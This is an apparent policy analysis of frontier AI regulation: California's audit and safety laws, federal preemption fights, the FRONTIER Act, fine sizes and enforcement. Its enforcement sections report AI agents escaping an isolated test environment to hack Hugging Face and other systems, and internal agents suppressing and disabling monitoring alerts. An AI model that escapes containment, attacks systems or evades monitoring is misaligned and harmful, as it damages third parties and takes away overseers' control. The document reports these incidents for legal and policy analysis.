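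The standards may matter in court even though audits are voluntary. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit performed under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to want a loose standard, one that a superficial audit costing, say, $200,000 would meet as well as a thorough one costing $3 million.

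The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed the August cuts in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. It complained that the state would approve auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit, and that applicants would not have to show any minimum experience. It also asked who would formally "identify" a standard that courts were supposed to consider. These are fair concerns that supporters of strict audits should share.

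The Alliance instead wanted California to rely on international standards and accreditation, and recommended risk management programmes and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. These alternatives would be much easier for its members. International standards would spare companies from preparing a separate audit for each state, but agreeing on them could take a long time. The EU had just postponed its high-risk duties partly because its standards were late.

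The opposition was divided. OpenAI is listed as a member of the Alliance, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that it announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them. The state-written standards were gone by then, so its support is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted them. It is also unclear whether the Alliance's letter led to the cuts, since legislators may have dropped the new commission because it would have needed staff and money.

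An auditor's wish to please its client can also weaken an audit, and AB 1405 tries to limit this. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or seek a job with the company during the audit. It also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at that company within the previous 12 months. But the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 removes the most direct incentive by forbidding any payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

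The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* records that industry associations, including TechCA, opposed the bill in 2025. The bill's listed supporters, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, were not widely known. The bill still passed, so industry opposition does not always stop a bill, even on a technical subject.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. According to Mondaq, its criteria for the higher tier are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. Mondaq gives two new deadlines for the auditors' register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, about four months before the agency's first deadline. A tight schedule favours whoever already has a usable draft, often a large developer, an accounting firm or an international standards body.

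Two months after the order, the state's advisers recommended returning to something like the approach that legislators had cut in August. Under the recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. The agency prepared the recommendations with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: three professors and a former White House official who had earlier worked at Google and Twitter. The governor's office lists none of the four as a current employee of a developer. If the legislature agrees, state officials will write the standards, but they will still need information that mostly comes from the companies.

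### What companies put in their public comments

Tran and colleagues tested whether companies' written comments on American federal AI policy contain more evidence than anyone else's, as one might expect if technical knowledge gives companies influence. They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, all of which had led to some government response. After removing very short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its accuracy against 101 documents they had labelled by hand.

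Companies cited fewer sources than most other organisations in comments of the same length. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies, civil-society groups about 2.3 times and universities about 2.4 times. Universities also cited roughly eight times as much research as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control the information regulators receive.

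This finding differs from that of Wagner and colleagues' study of toxic-substance rules, in which regulated firms wrote most of the detailed comments. AI may be different because universities and advocacy groups publish so much about it. But the studies also used different methods, and counting citations probably understates how much information only developers have. A developer that writes "our filters miss about 4% of these requests" gives a regulator new information without citing anything, while a university can cite 20 published papers that the regulator could have found for itself.

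Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms make assertions and their associations supply the legal argument. An industry could then be well represented even if most of its members sent letters that gave little support for their claims. Of the research papers by their own staff that companies cited, 64% had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the company figure is based on only 117 citations.

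The study measures what commenters submitted, not whether officials acted on it. It covers all kinds of business and AI policy, so it can't show how a few frontier developers behave when a rule is aimed at them. Companies can also use channels that leave no public comment, such as private meetings and seats on working groups. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If officials writing AI rules do too, a developer with unpublished test results could be very persuasive in a meeting.

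### Dilution or workable rules?

A developer that asks for a softer rule may be protecting its profits, or it may be the only participant who knows that the original wouldn't work, and often both are true. The lobbying rarely shows which explanation applies, because a company will call almost any unwelcome duty unworkable, so what happens after the rule is softened is better evidence.

| Provision | What would suggest it made the rule workable | What would suggest dilution |
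|---|---|---|
| EU code: no outside evaluator if the developer can't find one | Developers use the exception less as more evaluators become available | Qualified evaluators report that developers never asked them or offered unusable terms |
| EU code: no outside evaluator for a model similar to a safe one | Later tests find few surprises in exempted models | Exempted models turn out to have dangerous abilities that outsiders would have looked for |
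| SB 53: the developer proposes its own schedule for risk summaries | Summaries follow major changes in the models or their use | Developers choose long gaps, and important changes fall between summaries |
| SB 813: competing companies help identify standards | Some of the resulting standards are costly for the companies that proposed them | Every large developer already meets the standards on the first day |

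Most of this evidence doesn't exist yet. Some of it may stay hidden even once it exists, because California's reports are confidential and companies control access to their models. The EU's exception for companies that can't find evaluators would be the easiest to check, since the AI Office could ask the evaluators.

For now, workability seems to justify the changes to the EU's code better than those to SB 813. The code kept a demanding duty and added exceptions that address real problems, even if companies could abuse them. In California, critics worried that state standards would conflict with international ones. Legislators could have required the commission's standards to align with international ones where possible, as the final law does for the auditors' criteria, but they removed the state's safety standards instead. Cost may explain why they dropped the commission, but the agency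 that took over the rest of its work could have written minimum standards too.

It also helps to compare a final rule with what a company proposed. Anthropic published a model framework while the states were debating their bills, expressly to inform legislators. In CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks, Anthropic's was the only one without security measures such as protection for model weights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble Anthropic's proposal in many ways, but legislators did more than copy it.

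California's decision to put competitors in the same working group could also limit exaggeration. If one engineer says a test takes four months and a rival's engineer has just finished it in three weeks, the agency will hear about it. But if the companies would all rather avoid the test, the group gives them an easy chance to agree on the same objection, and its safety experts may be the only people able to challenge it.

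## Federal attempts to override or replace state rules

Opponents who lose in a state can seek federal action instead. A single federal statute could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and prevent a fourth state from enacting its own. To weaken the laws one at a time, opponents must persuade three legislatures and three governors, then start again when another state acts.

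Trade associations have also had trouble winning in the states. CCIA, for example, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, too many for any association to fight one by one. He estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about three frontier laws that share a template and put their main duties on a handful of companies.

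### A federal duty that one person could cancel

The federal government had a binding frontier rule before any state did. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order, also without a vote in Congress, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

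The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it. A final regulation would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and defend its decision in court. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in American bills to Biden's order. Although the order is no longer in force, its 10²⁶ threshold is now in three state statutes, which a president cannot revoke.

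### Two attempts through bills that had to pass

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass without the usual 60 votes. Each provision in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate supporters tied the ban to federal broadband money.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and the other 47 senators opposed the ban on state AI rules, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz of Texas and then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters gained nothing by voting for the ban once it was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to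 remove it.

The coalition against the ban included Democrats, Republican governors, child-safety groups and the forty attorneys general who had written to Congress that May. Its members disagreed about how to regulate AI, and many had probably never considered frontier models, but they all wanted Congress to remove the ban. It threatened state laws on deepfakes and children's safety as well as frontier rules, so people with no stake in SB 53 or the RAISE Act also opposed it. A ban limited to catastrophic-risk laws would have given Blackburn much less reason to object.

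House Republican leaders tried again that November, with Trump's support, through the defence bill that Congress passes every year. A senator who disliked preemption might have accepted it to avoid voting against military pay. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which gives both parties a say in its contents, and the leaders gave up in early December after Democrats and some Republicans objected. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, a year later, members of Congress were trying to use the next defence bill to restrict chip exports to China.

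### What the December 2025 order can do without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, soon after the defence bill attempt failed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. The order required the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also become ineligible for whatever money in a federal broadband programme is not needed for building networks.

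Neither tool cancels a state law. The task force has no preemption statute to enforce, so it must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Under the funding condition, a state may decide to keep its law and give up the money. It could also argue in court that only Congress can attach such a condition.

The Federal Trade Commission tried a third approach in July 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would not bind the courts, though it might make a state's lawyers more cautious.

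The lawsuits so far have concerned Colorado's anti-discrimination law. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. The replacement, which Governor Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices and, according to EPIC, removes many important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have led legislators to act sooner, but Polis had been asking for changes since 2024. Broadband Breakfast's review of the federal campaign, published in late November, mentions no suit against the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws.

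The order also failed to stop new frontier laws in Democratic states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July. In Republican Utah, however, Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent. The bill had the same 10²⁶ threshold and would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House had written to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

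The letter had no more legal force in Utah than it would have had in Illinois. It probably worked in Utah because a Republican White House could influence the Republicans who controlled the legislature. Federal pressure therefore seems to work best before enactment and in states that the president's party runs. Even there, the effect may not last. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

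### Federal safety rules by order and by promise

The White House briefly considered a safety rule of its own after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which risky models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

The draft order that followed in May was much weaker than this. It would have let developers volunteer to share a model with the government up to 90 days before release, and it ruled out penalties, licences and preclearance. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes how David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, passed on Silicon Valley's objections by phone in the hours before the ceremony, which the White House then cancelled. Trump said the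 next day that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

He signed another version on 2 June. It gave the government access for up to 30 days and again ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The idea of a mandatory review had already disappeared by the May draft, which was voluntary, so the visible loss from the objections was up to 60 days of testing time.

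One man with access to the president could make the case against the May draft on the day, so its opponents didn't need to build a broad coalition or count votes.

But presidents can also use their discretion against developers. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Congress had not voted for such a scheme. Veto player theory predicts this kind of wide executive discretion.

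These restrictions gave developers a selfish reason to want a statute. In October, Anthropic drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would forbid every other federal department from suspending a model. A company that had just lost three weeks of business might well accept outside evaluators in exchange for a hearing before a judge.

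The White House returned to voluntary promises on September 29, when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord did not need any legislature's approval, and no court can enforce it. It may still help supporters of binding rules, because Meta and xAI will find it harder to call an outside audit unworkable after promising one.

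### Trading preemption for safety duties

Preemption on its own had failed in Congress, so two House members tried combining it with federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. According to AI Central's *Passing The Buck*, the draft included transparency rules for frontier models and a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

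Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the freeze would not have overridden the state frontier laws, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it could have preempted all three. DLA Piper is probably right, because a duty to assess a frontier model's risks is hard to separate from regulating its development, and the sponsors' next bill openly targeted the same three laws.

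Democrats, the consumer group Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO objected that the draft would take away tools states were already using. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against other state measures. Many Republicans and industry groups complained that the freeze should also cover laws on how businesses use AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. The sponsors never formally introduced the draft.

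The draft's critics wanted opposite changes but together denied it a majority, so cohesion among opponents can't fully explain why proposals fail. Opponents can block a new law without agreeing on an alternative, because everyone who votes no gets the same result. Companies that want to replace SB 53 have a harder task, because changing an existing law takes a majority for a particular alternative.

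On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. In exchange, developers would face federal duties stricter in most respects than any state's.

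| | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Outside checks | Illinois only: a yearly audit against the developer's own framework | A similar yearly audit; for the very largest developers, a licensed verifier also judges whether the framework is adequate |
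| Stolen model weights | Generally reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable whether or not anyone is hurt |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary can restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

A 30-day breach could cost $30 million under the federal bill. The verifier is an even bigger change, because it would test whether a framework controls the risk. A vague framework should fail that test, though it might satisfy an Illinois auditor. The benchmark is still loose, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree widely about both.

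Critics found ways the exchange could go wrong for the states. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill does not tie its preemption of state rules to the federal duties. If a company persuaded a court that mandatory safety reports violate free speech, the court could strike down the reporting requirement and leave the ban on state rules in place. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules.

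Timing could cause a similar gap. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would give the new federal office 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Verification might start up to a year after the office licensed the first suitable organisation. If the ban on state rules applied from enactment and the office missed its deadlines, developers could spend months under weaker duties than they have now. The head of the office could also raise the bill's computing and revenue thresholds by regulation, so that it covered fewer companies. The sponsors could prevent most of these problems by delaying preemption until the federal duties were in force.

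### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The July bill would have barred states from setting stricter rules in the areas it covered. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The revision would also widen incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. According to a *Politico* report that Lau and colleagues cite, Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the revision's full text by the end of November.

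A federal floor takes away most of what the industry hoped to get from the deal, because developers would have to follow the federal law and any stricter state law. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that the goal was a consistent national standard, not preemption "for its own sake". Measured against that goal, the revised bill is not much better for his members than the present situation, and it adds federal fines.

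Courts would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 48 hours but no audit, while the federal law allows 72 hours and requires an audit. The state law would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits, so the answer would depend on whether a judge compares whole statutes or single provisions.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed a way around this on the same panel. Congress would copy the strongest protections that any state has adopted, and courts would then settle only direct conflicts between state and federal duties. Companies would get a nearly uniform standard but would have to follow the strictest version everywhere. They would still lack what many of them want most, a guarantee that no state will pass a stricter law the following year.

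Anthropic's October draft is closer to a ceiling on state rules, since it would override certain state laws, including some in California. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are compatible only if the draft would itself be a strong federal law. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. ARI would accept narrow preemption only if government set the standards rather than leaving them to developers alone.

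### The same votes protect state laws and block federal ones

The Senate has had as little success with binding duties as with preemption. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators were working on a draft that would give developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The following day, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. By mid-October, Congress had left for the election campaign without passing any AI law.

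A bill with bipartisan sponsors can still stall in the Senate. The majority leader largely decides which bills reach the floor, and any senator can block passage by unanimous consent. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to avoid the 60-vote requirement by using a budget bill. Supporters of frontier AI duties can't easily do the same, because a requirement to test a model has little to do with the federal budget.

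The House also moved slowly. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Newer proposals are at an even earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published only an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November. (Senator Mark Warner had used the same name in July for a plan to have a federal standards institute test models.) The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would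 have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Anyone who wanted to weaken the law after enactment could therefore seek cuts to the agency's budget, because without enough staff to finish reviews on time, the agency could only delay releases.

All these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. A safety bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and then Trump's signature. Overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and, on those figures, about 31 House Republicans. For this reason, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*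 (2026) expects the Democrats to press for frontier rules but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain.

Preemption is harder to pass now than it was in 2025, because its supporters can no longer start in a Republican House. Ted Lieu, who will hold House Democrats' fourth-highest post, accepts preemption in principle but would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trump, whose March 2026 framework asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", has little reason to sign a law that leaves stricter state rules in place. A deal would need a text that both men prefer to the current mix of state laws and voluntary federal schemes, and so far nobody has written one.

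## Whether the rules are enforced

Congress has left the state frontier AI laws in place, but they will change little if nobody enforces them. As of the end of November 2026, officials could fine developers only in California and, since August, in the EU, because the main duties in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

An official can punish a developer only if the law covers what the developer did and the official has information that proves it. The official also needs staff who understand the evidence, a penalty large enough to matter, and the will to take on a rich company. If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. For example, an official can't impose a billion-dollar fine on a company for conduct the law doesn't cover.

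### How large a fine has to be

A developer that cares only about money will compare what it saves by breaking a rule with the expected penalty. If *p* is the probability that officials detect and punish the breach, and *F* is the fine, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*. Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968.

For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The table assumes the company could save $5 million by ignoring a duty.

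| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine if *p* is 10% | Value of *p* at which the fine outweighs the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | None |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | None |
| EU | $1.2 billion | $120 million | Above about 0.4% |

A fine for one violation of the state laws would cost this company less than complying, even if punishment were certain. But if a court counted ten violations of SB 53, the fines could reach $10 million, which would outweigh the saving from not complying if *p* were above 50%. These are maximum fines, and Public.Law's text of SB 53 ties the actual amount to the severity of the violation.

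A public finding of unsafe conduct could lose a developer business as well as bring a fine. Losing a $50 million contract with a bank, for example, would cost the company fifty times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The law may therefore work mainly by exposing developers' broken promises, so it is especially important that officials can discover them.

### An early complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

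In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own safety framework. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber risk.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

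This dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company wrote itself. OpenAI drafted the framework, interpreted the unclear sentence and ran the tests used to decide whether that sentence applied. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's reading was wrong or that its tests had missed the model's autonomy. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group cannot bring the case itself.

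OpenAI also arguably had 30 days to publish and justify the explanation in its safety report as a change to the framework, unless the report only explained what the framework had always meant and did not narrow the promise. The Attorney General is not known to have taken any public action over the complaint, so no court has settled this.

The July hack suggests that long-range autonomy is a poor test for whether safeguards can be left out, because a developer may not know how long its agents can operate alone until they do it. The hack doesn't prove the Midas Project right, since it involved different models.

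### The Hugging Face hack and the gap in SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on these models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They broke into its servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the number of agents at about 700.

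The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported in September, although a clearer example of a developer losing control of its models would be hard to find. The wording of the law's four-part definition of a "critical safety incident" shows why the hack did not qualify.

| Type of incident | Limiting words in SB 53 | How they apply to the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or unauthorised access to, a frontier model's weights | "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported deaths or injuries |
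| Harm from a catastrophic risk | "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Would need more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

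The third type fits the hack except for its last five words, which require an injury. A model could break into a thousand companies without meeting this part of the definition, as long as nobody was hurt. The requirement suits software badly, though it might suit cars or medical devices, where injury is the usual sign of failure. When an AI agent escapes and does little damage, officials have a chance to act before another one does a lot.

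The fourth type requires no injury, so it gave the strongest grounds for making OpenAI report. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI's evaluation was arguably not designed for that, because it tested the agents' hacking skills. The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than escaped while nobody was watching, and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. An official could reasonably decide either way on whether OpenAI had to report.

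A later disclosure seems closer to the fourth type. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October it had found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were in internal use, the exception for evaluations may not apply. The state would have to show that agents had actually used deception to do this and that doing so had increased the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

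Wiener blames Newsom for choosing a narrower law over SB 1047, and he has a point. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording would have given the state a better case, though OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk.

The gap in SB 53 probably made little practical difference in the case of the July hack. OpenAI announced the hack on 21 July, and California would have allowed it 15 days from discovery to report. The gap matters more for earlier and smaller incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal, according to California's complaint as described in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026). A duty to report any escape from a test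 environment could have warned officials before July.

But a reporting duty works only if the developer notices the incident. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. If OpenAI simply missed the signs, a wider definition would not have produced an earlier report, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The law would also have had to require developers to monitor their agents.

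### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced the hack.

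The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws on its title page. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The title page does not cite SB 53. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, its company OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

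Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble breaches of SB 53. The state says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled customers and the public about how securely it tested its models. But those policies might not be in OpenAI's published framework, and its statements about secure testing might not count as statements about catastrophic risk.

The older laws also give a judge more power over the company.

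| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A missing document, an unreported incident, certain misleading statements, or a breach of the developer's own framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Conduct that harms or endangers a community or many people |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | None |
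| Can a judge order safer testing? | The penalty clause provides only for a fine | Yes | Yes |

The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the penalty would then be $2,500 instead of up to $1 million, and IBTimes UK reports that the state is asking for $2,500. So the lawsuit doesn't seem to test SB 53's own penalty clause.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. If it instead counted one violation by one defendant for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $2.5 billion. Bonta called the hack "only one of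 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that these were cases the company itself had reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

California is suing OpenAI and wants the court to require proper monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. If the state wins, a judge could impose requirements that California's frontier AI law does not contain. They would bind only OpenAI, though other developers might adopt them to avoid a similar suit.

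### OpenAI's answer and the main disputes

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the hack and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also denies obstructing the investigation. Detrow and Myrow report that the company replied that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe.

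OpenAI is right that the problem is wider than one company. Bonta's office has referred to critical cyber safety incidents at several frontier laboratories. But the state does not have to sue every developer at once, and it makes sense to start with the case that seems most serious. OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out will look stronger if Bonta takes no action against other developers that had comparable incidents.

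The dispute over information is harder for outsiders to judge. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company can hold several briefings and still withhold important documents, but it can also have good reasons to redact them, such as keeping an unpatched vulnerability secret. California doesn't yet require an independent audit, so the office had no auditor's report to compare with OpenAI's account.

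The central question on the merits is whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The state says it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their usual protections and tested them in a flawed environment. Removing protections is weak evidence of carelessness, because a developer needs to know what a model can do without them. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI removed them without adequate isolation or monitoring. If agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack, as the state claims, OpenAI will struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

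Public nuisance law adds a balancing test. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that testing prevents harm, and that a broad order would lead developers to test less or move their tests to other states. That would be a good reason to reject a ban on testing without safeguards, but a much weaker objection to an order to keep the tests isolated and watch the agents, because the same tests could still go ahead.

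The case may be valuable even if California loses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

### Staff and other enforcers

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes Attorney General Bonta's plan to add technical staff by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His office has to divide its staff among many subjects. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into nonconsensual sexual images made with xAI's Grok, and it is preparing to enforce new laws on children's chatbots and AI toys.

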